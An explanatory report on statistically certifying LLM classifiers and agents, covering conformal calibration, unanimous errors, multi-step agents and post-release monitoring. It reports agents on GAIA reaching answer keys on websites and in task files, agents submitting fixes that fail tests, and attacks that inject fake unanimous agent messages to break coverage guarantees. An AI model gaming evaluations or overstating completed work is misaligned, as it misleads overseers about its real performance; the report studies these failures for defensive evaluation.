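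In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wang and colleagues say that the method "intercepts" 81.9% of these errors. In the revised paper, they caution that a system that stops at the first single-option set might already have acted on some of these questions in an earlier round.

The method can flag unanimous errors because the models give probabilities as well as choices. Three models can all give the highest probability to the same option while leaving some on others, which a vote count would miss. In engineering, an average probability of only 0.5% was enough for an option to enter the final set.

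The results varied widely by subject. In law, the sets flagged 97.5% of the unanimous wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so they hardly distinguished the two. In mathematics, they flagged only 11.4% of the wrong ones. Simply deferring whenever the leading option's average probability was below 95% worked about as well overall, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. Compared with this rule, conformal calibration mainly added the coverage guarantee and a list of options for the reviewer.

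### How often every reply is wrong in the same way

When a system strongly favours a wrong answer, repeated calls mostly return that same answer. Such errors can pass even the strictest agreement threshold, unanimity, so no threshold can screen them out without deferring every case.

Unanimous errors were common in Mouzouni's trial. GPT-4.1's flagged sets on MMLU were the questions it answered identically all ten times. Of these, 16% had no acceptable answer, so unanimous errors made up 14.2% of all questions. Deferring every question with any disagreement would have lowered the error rate only from 20% to 16%.

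The corresponding share of all MMLU questions was about 24% for Llama 4 Maverick and 10% for Mistral Small. On BigBench, GPT-4.1's figure was 18%. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of these cases, but probably not most.

Larger models don't seem to make fewer of the errors that an agreement check misses. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's most probable answer all had the same wrong meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so an agreement check would miss a larger share of their errors.

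Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the four models tested. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

There seem to be no comparable published rates for the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is a small test by an engineer, described in *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*. The engineer asked Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast to work out the total playing time of a season in eight sports leagues, five times per run. Accuracy closely followed the consistency of the answers (R² = 0.94). The five results furthest from the trend all came from the two most obscure leagues, and in four of them the answers were more consistent than accurate. In some of these, the model's guesses at the number of games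 were repeatedly too high.

The engineer suggests first asking the model a simple, checkable question on the same topic with web search turned off, and not relying on it if it can't answer. Eight leagues are too few to show how well this works elsewhere.

### What calibration can do about unanimous errors

Calibration can estimate how often unanimous answers are wrong, but it can't identify which ones. In the retailer's table, six of the 300 unanimous tickets are wrong, and those six are included in every row. The retailer can therefore expect about 2% of future unanimous answers to be wrong and be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.9%.

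If unanimous errors are too common, the calibrated rule keeps its guarantee only by deferring every case, so the retailer can't automate any decisions. At a 10% tolerance, conformal risk control would have made GPT-4.1 defer every MMLU question, because its joint error rate was 14.2% even at the strictest threshold.

This protection requires accurate labels and exchangeable tickets. A judge model that makes the same mistakes as the system would not count them as errors, and a new kind of ticket could add errors without lowering agreement.

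Reducing the number of unanimous errors requires information from outside the system, such as a second model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also trained a small classifier on one model's internal activity as it processed another model's answers. When Llama-3.1-70B processed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the classifier detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.48 for semantic entropy.

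This method requires internal access only to the second model, so a retailer could run an open-weight model alongside a vendor's closed sorter. The retailer would need labelled mistakes to train the classifier and a separate set of tickets to calibrate the threshold. The classifier's score can then replace the agreement count in either conformal risk control or the threshold tests.

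## Certifying agents that take many steps

An AI agent works through a task in several steps. It looks things up, calls other software, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Mouzouni didn't test any agents and left them to future work.

Suppose the retailer replaces its sorter with an agent that resolves tickets. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, issues a refund and emails the customer. The statistics from earlier sections still apply, but the evaluator must decide what counts as one sample and what counts as one answer.

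### What changes when the system acts

Asking the sorter about one ticket ten times did no harm, but ten live runs of the refund agent could pay the customer ten times. The evaluator therefore needs a test copy of the order database, with a dummy payment service and mailbox, and must restore it to the same state before every run. Otherwise the second run would find an order that the first had already refunded. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, notes that if earlier runs modify the database, this breaks the assumption that the runs are exchangeable.

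An agent's run also takes more computation than a single reply. On a set of software-repair tasks, Mehta found that runs averaged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 steps for Gemini 3 Pro, so ten runs of one task can take hundreds of steps.

An agent with web access may find the answer key. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that an audit of its tests on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, found agents going straight to websites that hosted the answers. The task files also contained the correct answers, in a directory the agent could open. The Princeton team blocked access to both sources.

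Grouping runs is also harder. One run may look up the order before the policy and another may do the reverse, yet both can end in the correct refund. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that exact comparison treats two runs as different even if the only difference is an extra action. Two runs can also call the same tools in the same order but refund different amounts. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore measures the sequence of tools separately from the arguments the agent passes to them.

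### Certifying the end state

The evaluator can certify the end state of a run, one decision inside the run, or each component of the system. The end state matters most for deciding whether to release the system. For the retailer, an acceptable end state could be one where the right customer received the right amount and an accurate email, and nothing else changed.

An agent's report that it has finished is not enough to certify that it solved the task. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) examined 1,750 runs on 50 software-repair tasks. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but only 44% of its runs passed the tests. Llama 4 submitted a fix in 99% of runs and solved the task in 18%.

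An agent can also reach the correct end state despite a bad step, such as refunding the right customer without the required identity check. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, show that the rate of accepted runs with any failure is the rate of accepted runs whose final answer is visibly wrong plus the rate of accepted runs whose only failure came earlier. If these are 3% and 4%, checking final answers finds only the 3%. The test of acceptability should therefore include any rules the agent must follow along the way.

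With such a test, the simplest way to certify the agent is to run it once on each ticket, count the successes and calculate the binomial floor. An agent that succeeded on 187 of 199 tickets would pass under the earlier release rule. As with the sorter, the accuracy of a vote over K runs can't replace this single-run figure if the live agent will run only once per ticket.

Repeated runs of one task are correlated, as are repeated calls to the sorter. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured correlations between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of their seven collections of runs. In one collection, 40 runs on each task gave only about as much information as two independent runs.

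Gan and colleagues study how many runs a judge model can assess without human help. On a collection of web tasks with eight runs each, a certificate that treated all runs as independent let the judge decide 98% of the runs, with a permitted error rate of 20%. When they resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of resamples, although the certificate allowed for only 5%. They solve this by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the runs on a task together. A certificate based on one run per ticket avoids the problem.

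### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agent benchmarks often report two numbers from repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.8 and five runs, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one benefits from a high pass@k. The refund agent gets one attempt at each ticket, so the retailer needs the single-run success rate. It also needs pass^k if customers with the same problem should get the same treatment.

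On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-4o succeeded in 60% of single runs but completed only 25% of tasks in all eight runs, according to figures Mehta cites from the benchmark's makers. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would have completed only 1.7% of tasks all eight times. It must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents based on 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on 26 checked τ-bench tasks. They measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

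(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and would score 0 if exactly half succeed. Four successes in five give 0.36. Other scores compare the mix of actions, their order, and the resources each run used.

| Measure | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% to 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.77 to 0.90 |
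| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Consistency in resources used | 0.68 to 0.81 |

These are the tracker's latest figures. *New Paper*, a plain-language account by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but that range comes from a faulty formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero.

High consistency doesn't mean that an agent is good. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency because it fails regularly, while one with 66.5% accuracy scores 0.69.

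Researchers at Princeton University call the gap between pass@k and pass^k "substantial" for all the models. Their published scores allow a rough estimate of this gap for two runs. With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of C means that two runs of the same task end differently about 0.625 × (1 − C) of the time. For the most consistent agent (C = 0.87, accuracy 79.0%), that is about 8%. It would succeed at least once in two runs (pass@2) on about 83% of tasks and both times (pass^2) on about 75%. For the least consistent agent (C = 0.55, accuracy 50.3%), the figures are about 64% and 36%.

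The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are clearly more accurate than their predecessors. On GAIA, however, these two scored no higher than their predecessors on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so an agent running at a higher temperature could vary more.

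The retailer can certify repeatability directly by running each ticket five times and counting it as a success only if all five runs end acceptably. Each ticket then gives one yes-or-no result, so the binomial floor applies even though the five runs are correlated.

### What the agent's path reveals

Mehta tested whether variation in an agent's actions reveals mistakes. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The agent could search for document titles, retrieve a document or give its final answer.

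Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, GPT-5 took 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro took 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2. All four models were more accurate on questions where they took few different sequences.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, 1–2 paths | Accuracy, 4 or more paths | Accuracy when 3 runs agree | Share of questions where 3 runs agree |
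|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Difficulty explains part of the gap, since hard questions produce both more paths and more mistakes. After controlling for difficulty, the link between paths and mistakes remained for three models but disappeared for Claude. The accuracy figures also depend on lenient grading, which accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Under exact matching, Claude's accuracy falls from 81.5% to 43.6%.

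Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama's accuracy was 71.7% when its runs diverged early and 85.8% when they diverged later. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. But agreement at the second step predicted wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. The best measure based on complete runs reached 0.62 to 0.78, depending on the model.

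Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three models, but by about one point for Gemini. Answering every question by majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Some errors repeat no matter what the evaluator does. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, the model took only one or two paths and its majority answer was wrong.

The retailer would need labelled questions before relying on the agreement rule, although Mehta counts it as an advantage that the rule needs no held-out calibration set. The rule's error rate was about 12% for three models and 27% for Gemini, and the retailer couldn't detect such a difference without labels. It could also apply the rule only where all three runs can happen in a test copy or have no side effects.

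### Voting on an action before taking it

The retailer can use repeated sampling safely by pausing the agent just before it does something irreversible. In the refund example, the agent runs until it first proposes a refund. The evaluator saves the conversation and the state of the database, then samples the agent's next action ten times without executing any of the proposals. The evaluator then groups the proposals and ranks the groups by frequency, as with ordinary answers.

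*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) groups proposed actions by two-way entailment and looks for the dominant group. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task as well as their meaning. For refunds, it is safer to compare the recipient, amount and payment method exactly and ignore the wording of any note.

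To calibrate the vote, a reviewer marks which proposed actions are acceptable for each ticket in a set. The rank score, threshold and reliability level then work as before, with one decision point per ticket. If the live system carries out the winning proposal, the vote is part of the system under test, so the reliability level applies to what customers get at that step.

All ten proposals share the same history, so if the agent has already looked up the wrong order, it may propose the same wrong refund ten times. The reviewer should therefore judge the action against the customer's actual order rather than the one the agent looked up. The certificate doesn't cover later steps, such as stating the right amount in the email.

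### Combining component certificates

Cohorte AI advises TrustGate users to certify each component of a complex system separately, rather than the whole pipeline as a black box. In its example, a retriever that finds documents is certified at 94%, a reranker that puts them in order at 91%, and a generator that writes the answer at 87%. These figures help a developer find the weakest component, but they don't measure how often all three work together, which is what a customer needs.

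If the failures are independent and the answer is right only when every component succeeds, the pipeline's success rate is 0.94 × 0.91 × 0.87, or about 74%. Without independence, the union bound still limits the pipeline's failure rate to 6% + 9% + 13% = 28%, so it succeeds at least 72% of the time. It can't succeed more than 87% of the time, the success rate of its weakest component.

Dependence between components moves the true rate within this range. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, Lin and colleagues give

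P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a task has two steps and each succeeds half the time. They succeed together half the time if both succeed when the same coin lands heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Multiplying the two success rates gives 25% in either case.

Difficult cases often cause failures at several steps, which makes the correlation positive. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured an average correlation of 0.30 between the two stages of a system that detects and classifies network attacks. If the retriever and reranker had that correlation, both would succeed 87.6% of the time, instead of the 85.5% given by multiplying their success rates.

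The calculation also assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail. Lin and colleagues point out that this isn't true of agents that retry failed steps, so the pipeline could succeed more often than its component rates imply.

The 72% is guaranteed only if the three component rates are exact, but reliability levels are estimates. Suppose each level came from 199 cases. To be 95% confident in all three floors at once, the evaluator can divide the 5% risk equally among them. The union bound then guarantees only about 58% for the whole pipeline. If the retailer instead tested the whole pipeline on 199 tickets and got a level of 74%, the floor would be about 69%, and the test would use a third as many cases.

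Li's experiments also support testing the pipeline as a whole. With a large enough sample, auditing complete runs directly gave a bound on failures 13.7% tighter than the union bound. Combining separate certificates for the two stages with an estimate of how often both fail together tightened the union bound by only 0.6% on average.

### Using the inputs a component will receive

Cohorte AI says that each component can have its own test questions, and that a developer who improves one component only has to recertify that one. Both practices are risky. A generator that reaches 87% when tested on correct documents may do much worse when the retriever gives it the wrong ones. Changing the retriever also changes the generator's inputs, so the generator's old certificate may no longer apply.

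Li tested classifiers on a different set of network traffic from the one used to calibrate them. In all 12 tests, every prediction set missed the correct label, even though the classifier's top choice was right up to 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator would at least have had a warning.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an evaluator calibrating each model in isolation, then deploying it where it can read other agents' answers. When the others unanimously give a wrong answer, the model often abandons its own correct one, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds, even if the questions haven't changed.

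It's better to send the calibration tickets through the full pipeline, record what each component receives and certify each component on those inputs. The evaluator can also measure each component only on tickets where all the earlier components succeeded. If the rates on those tickets are 94%, 91% and 87%, their product is exactly the pipeline's success rate, about 74%, whether or not the components fail independently.

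### Guarantees over whole runs

Several papers from 2026 apply conformal methods to complete runs. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) scores every stage of a pipeline and calibrates a cut-off for the highest score. If the highest score is within the cut-off, so are all the others, so ordinary conformal prediction covers all the stages at once. The stages may depend on each other in any way. The evaluator needs scores from every stage on the same calibration cases, and those cases must be exchangeable with future ones.

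With a 90% target on a three-stage pipeline that identifies names in text, Kotte reports joint coverage of 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% when each stage had its own 90% threshold. As the paper defines them, the scores measure each model's confidence in its own prediction and don't use the true label. A confidently wrong pipeline would therefore count as covered, so these percentages don't show how often the pipeline was right.

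Opoku and Banahene use labels for complete runs. They give each step a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, combine the scores as 1 − Π(1 − Sⱼ), and calibrate the highest combined risk at which the system may accept a run. The guarantee doesn't assume that steps are independent, even though the formula resembles a calculation for independent steps. Combining the scores badly makes the system hand over more runs than necessary, but the error limit still holds. That limit applies to the joint error rate, not to the error rate among accepted runs.

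A decision at the end of a run comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already issued. Opoku and Banahene therefore add an alarm that can interrupt the agent between steps. *Learn then Bet* (2026) also develops rules for intervening during a run. It assumes that whole runs are exchangeable within each of two groups, those that succeed and those that fail, but does not assume that the steps within a run are independent.

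*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) covers systems that can run only once per problem and must then decide whether to submit the answer. The guarantee treats each family of related problems, together with the system's output, as one unit. With 300 calibration families and a 6.5% tolerance, the cut-off may let through at most 18 wrong answers. The expected rate of wrong submissions among all new problems is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

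All these methods allow one step to affect the next, but they require exchangeability between runs or groups of runs. An agent can violate this if it remembers earlier tickets, or if its refunds change the stock records that the next run reads. If the live agent keeps a memory, calibration runs that each start from a clean copy don't represent how it will work. The retailer could clear the memory after every ticket. It could instead treat each day's tickets as one case, but then it would need many labelled days rather than many labelled tickets.

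## Keeping the certificate valid in use

A certificate applies to later tickets only while they remain exchangeable with the calibration set, and the retailer has little control over that after release.

### What can change after release

| Change | What the retailer would see | When to withdraw the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model without notice | Different replies to repeated test tickets, or nothing | When a second run confirms the difference |
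| Someone changes a prompt, tool or setting | An entry in a change log, if the vendor shares one | On the day of the change |
| The mix of tickets changes | New shares of topics, channels or queues | When the accuracy recalculated for the new mix falls below the requirement |
| Customers adapt to the sorter | A phrase or queue that grows after launch | When fresh labels show lower accuracy, or nobody has labelled the new kind of ticket |
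| Someone writes text to mislead the sorter | Often nothing in the averages | At once, for any channel the attacker can use |

AI systems sometimes change without notice to their users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from 2025. On three occasions, rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. Infrastructure bugs also degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Such changes can occur even when users request a fixed model version. In their work on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues point out that providers may still change the underlying software and hardware, or modify the model to block new jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety rules).

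Changing the help pages that the sorter searches creates a new system under test, just as changing the prompt does, even if the change looks like an improvement.

The certificate can remain valid when the mix of tickets changes if the retailer knows the sorter's accuracy on each kind. A kind that never appeared in the calibration set is a bigger problem. Suppose the certified floor is 92% and the requirement is 90%. If the sorter got every ticket about a new product wrong, the overall rate could fall below 90% once those tickets made up 2.2% of the total. The retailer can send all of these tickets to a person until someone has labelled a sample of them.

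Customers can also change their behaviour in response to the sorter. If they discover that the word "fraud" gets a faster reply, some will add it to ordinary complaints. An attacker chooses the wording and the cases after calibration, so past tickets can't be used to predict how often the sorter will fail. The certificate should state that it covers only ordinary traffic.

### How an average hides a weak group

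Suppose the sorter is right on 97% of ordinary tickets, which make up 90% of the total, and on 50% of technical ones, which make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 50% = 92.3%

The sorter gave acceptable answers for 923 of 1,000 labelled tickets. The lower bound on its reliability, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 90.8%, which meets a 90% requirement. But a customer with a technical problem still has a 50% chance of reaching the wrong team.

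Vladimir Vovk in 2013 and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues in 2021 showed that a stronger guarantee, exact coverage for each individual ticket, is impossible without further assumptions. A detailed ticket almost never recurs, so the calibration set contains no other examples of it, and the evaluator can't rule out that it behaves unlike all the similar ones. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every possible ticket would have to include each of the five queues at least 90% of the time, whatever the ticket said, which would make its lists useless.

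### Separate calibration for each group

Group-wise, or Mondrian, conformal prediction gives each group of tickets its own 90% guarantee. The evaluator sorts the calibration tickets into groups, calculates a threshold for each and applies the matching threshold to a new ticket. The guarantee holds because the usual proof applies within each group. The retailer can likewise report a reliability level and a floor for each group.

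A separate floor for technical tickets requires more labels. A random sample of 199 tickets would contain only about 20 technical ones. If ten of those 20 had acceptable answers, the floor for technical tickets would be 30%, which shows that there is a problem but gives little idea of its size. The retailer would have to label about 1,990 randomly sampled tickets to get 199 technical ones. If the web form identifies technical tickets, the retailer can draw 199 directly from that group, but it must then weight the groups by their real shares when calculating the overall accuracy.

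Several methods from 2026 are meant to come closer to per-case guarantees. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) had models write about eight topics, split the texts into single claims and removed the most doubtful ones. They counted a text as covered if every remaining claim was true, and aimed to cover 80% of texts. With one threshold for all texts, Mistral 7B's coverage was 85.6% for inventions and 73.3% for landmarks.

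The method trains a small network to predict a suitable threshold from the wording of the prompt, then corrects that prediction with a second set of labelled cases. The table shows how many percentage points coverage was from the target in an average category.

| Threshold | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Must the user know the category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all categories | 3.60 | 6.45 | No |
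| One per category | 0.33 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Predicted from the prompt | 0.87 | 0.85 | No |

The predicted thresholds worked almost as well as separate ones, but their coverage varied more across random splits. Rubashevskii and colleagues used 300 texts per category and consider several hundred necessary, so the method doesn't save many labels. All the methods removed roughly 80% to 90% of the claims. The scores came from token probabilities, so the retailer would need a different score for a sorter it accesses through an API.

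*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses a looser threshold for questions that look harder. A second model, the verifier, scores several sampled answers. Each cell below shows coverage in the weakest group of questions, then the average number of answers per set. The last column gives results for the more cautious of the paper's two main versions of the method.

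| Task | Target | One score threshold | Fixed number of top answers | Threshold adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70% | 49.3%, 0.90 | 55.9%, 1.00 | 69.2%, 0.99 |
| GSM8K | 95% | 79.9%, 4.73 | 86.5%, 1.00 | 88.8%, 4.59 |
| Flickr8k (image captions) | 97% | 85.2%, 1.84 | 93.2%, 1.00 | 95.2%, 1.42 |

On TriviaQA, the adjustment improved the weakest group's result by 20 points with only slightly larger sets. On GSM8K, it did only about two points better than returning the verifier's top-ranked answer, and needed more than four times as many answers. The weakest groups still missed the target on all three tasks. The theorem guarantees coverage for weighted averages built from the chosen measures of difficulty, which is weaker than guaranteeing it for every difficulty band in the table.

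*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary group-wise thresholds with a better score, which combines three models' ratings of each claim in a response. On medical questions with an 80% target, a single threshold covered 84%, 83% and 73% of the responses at low, medium and high risk of false claims. The group-wise method covered 79%, 79% and 80%. It also kept 71% of the claims instead of 6%, although much of that gain probably comes from the score.

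Separate calibration is the simplest choice for a retailer with a few known kinds of ticket, and it has the clearest guarantee. The learned thresholds are more useful when nobody can say in advance which cases are hard.

### Reweighting the calibration tickets

If only the mix of tickets has changed, the retailer can reuse its old labels by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose it has 99 calibration tickets, and technical tickets have since risen from 20% to 40% of the total. Each ticket's weight is the new share of its kind divided by the old share.

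| Kind of ticket | Tickets | Score 1 | Score 2 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 77 | 2 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 |
| Technical | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.4/0.2 = 2 |

Without weights, the threshold is 1, because 91 tickets score 1 and a 90% target requires only 90. With weights, those 91 tickets, 77 ordinary and 14 technical, count for 77 × 0.75 + 14 × 2 = 85.75. The total weight is 99.25 plus the weight of the new ticket, which the method treats as if it had an infinite score. That makes the total 100 if the new ticket is ordinary and 101.25 if it is technical. The tickets scoring at or below the threshold must have at least 90% of that total, which is 90 or 91.1. Because 85.75 is less than both, the threshold rises to 2. With the same weights, the estimated accuracy of the most frequent answer under the new mix is about 86%, down from 92%.

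Uneven weights reduce the information in the sample. These 99 tickets carry about as much information as 79 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw². If technical tickets rose to 80% of the total, this number would fall to about 31.

Reweighting restores the guarantee only if the sorter performs as before within each kind of ticket. Reweighting can't help with a kind that was absent from the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

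The example also assumes that the retailer knows the relevant kinds and their shares. Otherwise, it can train a classifier to distinguish old tickets from new ones, which takes no labels of acceptability. For a ticket x, the estimated weight is

w(x) = P(new given x)/P(old given x) × (number of old tickets)/(number of new tickets)

If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a ticket an 80% chance of being new, its weight is 4, the ratio of 80% to 20%. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, explain why this ratio is hard to estimate for text. Prompts can differ in so many ways that even a good classifier can't estimate it reliably. Some new prompts also look so unlike the old ones that their own weight is too large relative to the calibration set's, and the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

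Lin and colleagues first convert each prompt into an embedding and train the classifier on the embeddings. They then replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which keeps it from becoming extremely large. On MMLU, they report more reliable coverage than with standard calibration, especially when the shift is large.

Noh and colleagues calibrated on easier medical questions and tested on harder ones. With an 80% target, coverage in the three risk groups fell to 68%, 65% and 77%. After they resampled the calibration questions according to estimated weights, coverage was 76%, 84% and 75%, which is closer to the target in two groups but slightly further away in the high-risk group. Estimated weights are therefore a reasonable stopgap while the retailer collects new labels, but not a basis for a new certificate.

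### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the threshold after each labelled case. The method raises or lowers the working error tolerance, α_t:

next α_t = current α_t + γ(α − miss)

Here α is the target error rate, "miss" is 1 if the last set contained no acceptable answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working tolerance from 10% to 5.5%, which tends to make the next sets larger. A success would instead raise it to 10.5%.

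The long-run error rate approaches the target however the tickets change, even if they are not exchangeable. With these settings, the average error over T labelled tickets is within 19/T of the target. That is 9.5 percentage points after 200 tickets and 1.9 points after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak until there are many labels. The guarantee also requires sets that can grow to include every possible answer. A list of sampled queues meets this requirement only if the abstention flag counts as a success.

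The method suits tasks where the truth soon becomes known anyway. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) used it to forecast the quality scores of 50 AI agents from hourly signals. The forecast intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases, then narrowed again. The retailer, however, would have to pay a reviewer for each correction. The method also wouldn't restore the retailer's reliability level, because longer lists don't make the top answer more accurate.

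Scheduled recalibration is simpler. Mouzouni suggests running an updated model on the fixed calibration set, which takes little work because the cases already have labels. Those labels are enough when the answers are queue names, but a reviewer may have to judge new wordings when the answers are free-form.

The retailer can use a fixed set to check how a new version of the sorter handles last year's tickets, but not to detect a change in the tickets themselves. Every run also sends the vendor the same texts, so the retailer should replace part of the set at each recalibration and use new tickets for any release decision, as under the earlier release rule.

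### When other agents push towards a wrong answer

None of these repairs works well against an attacker who changes the context instead of the question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* tests this with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After calibration on answers the models gave alone, they received the same questions followed by six invented messages from other agents, all giving the same wrong option.

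Coverage fell to 73.9% with a 90% target and to 86.4% with a 95% target. It did not fall with a 99% target, but only because the sets included nearly every option. Coverage rose when the other agents disagreed among themselves or all gave the right answer. In a broader test with six models and seven kinds of task, unanimous wrong messages reduced coverage from 90% to 69.8%.

The average also hid the worst damage. When the four models' probabilities were pooled, overall coverage under pressure was 75.7%, but it fell from 87.3% to 47.4% on the tenth of questions where confidence had been just high enough for coverage before the attack. An attacker could exploit this without knowing the right answers, by attacking only the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence. Coverage on those questions would fall from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage would fall only from 90.1%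 to 86.0%, which a retailer could easily dismiss as noise.

Reweighting can't fix this, because the questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1. Even if the messages count as part of the input, there is no stable mix to weight towards, since the attacker can change them at any time. Calibrating each model separately didn't solve the problem either. Coverage held at 90% for Gemma but was still only 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama and 74% for Mistral.

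Calibrating under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when its set contains a single option would then have acted on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%.

The paper proposes a stress test for choosing between models, which counts how often each one abandons a correct answer when shown unanimous wrong messages. Models that switched more often also lost more coverage, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 in two groups of six models. Accuracy and confidence measured without pressure didn't predict the loss. The ranking carried over less strongly to other tasks, with a median correlation of −0.49. Six models are too few to set a pass mark, so the test can help a retailer compare vendors' models but can't show that any of them is safe.

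These experiments used token probabilities and small models, so the loss may differ for a vote among ten replies from a leading system. But voting may not prevent it, because all ten calls would contain the same misleading text. The retailer could adapt the stress test by adding a line to its labelled tickets claiming that several colleagues have already chosen a particular wrong queue.

### A monitoring plan

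The retailer can combine four checks.

The first is a fixed set of repeat questions to detect changes in the system. Chauvin and colleagues show that the best questions are those for which two candidates for the model's first token are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, a model returns the same first token every time if that token is clearly the most likely, even after a small update, but if two are almost tied, a tiny update can change which one it returns. The method finds these "border inputs" by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one reply. For most of the commercial APIs they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later checks compare new replies with the old ones, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that also use only the output.

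The vendor's sorter returns only queue names, so the retailer can check for updates using tickets on which the replies split almost evenly between two queues. If an update moves one ticket's split from 50:50 to 70:30, detecting the change with 80% probability takes about 90 calls before the update and 90 after. It's best to spread the calls over many such tickets, since an update may leave any one of them unaffected. The repeat set should also include labelled tickets with clear answers, because the retailer needs labels to tell whether a change in the sorter has reduced its accuracy.

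The second check is the agreement rate on live tickets. In the table for selective answering, 60% of the calibration tickets got ten identical replies. The retailer could draw 200 live tickets a week, sample ten replies to each, and compare the share with ten identical replies to that 60%. The difference has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a gap of 12 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The retailer could also track the shares of each queue, channel and language, and the number of unreadable replies, without any extra sampling.

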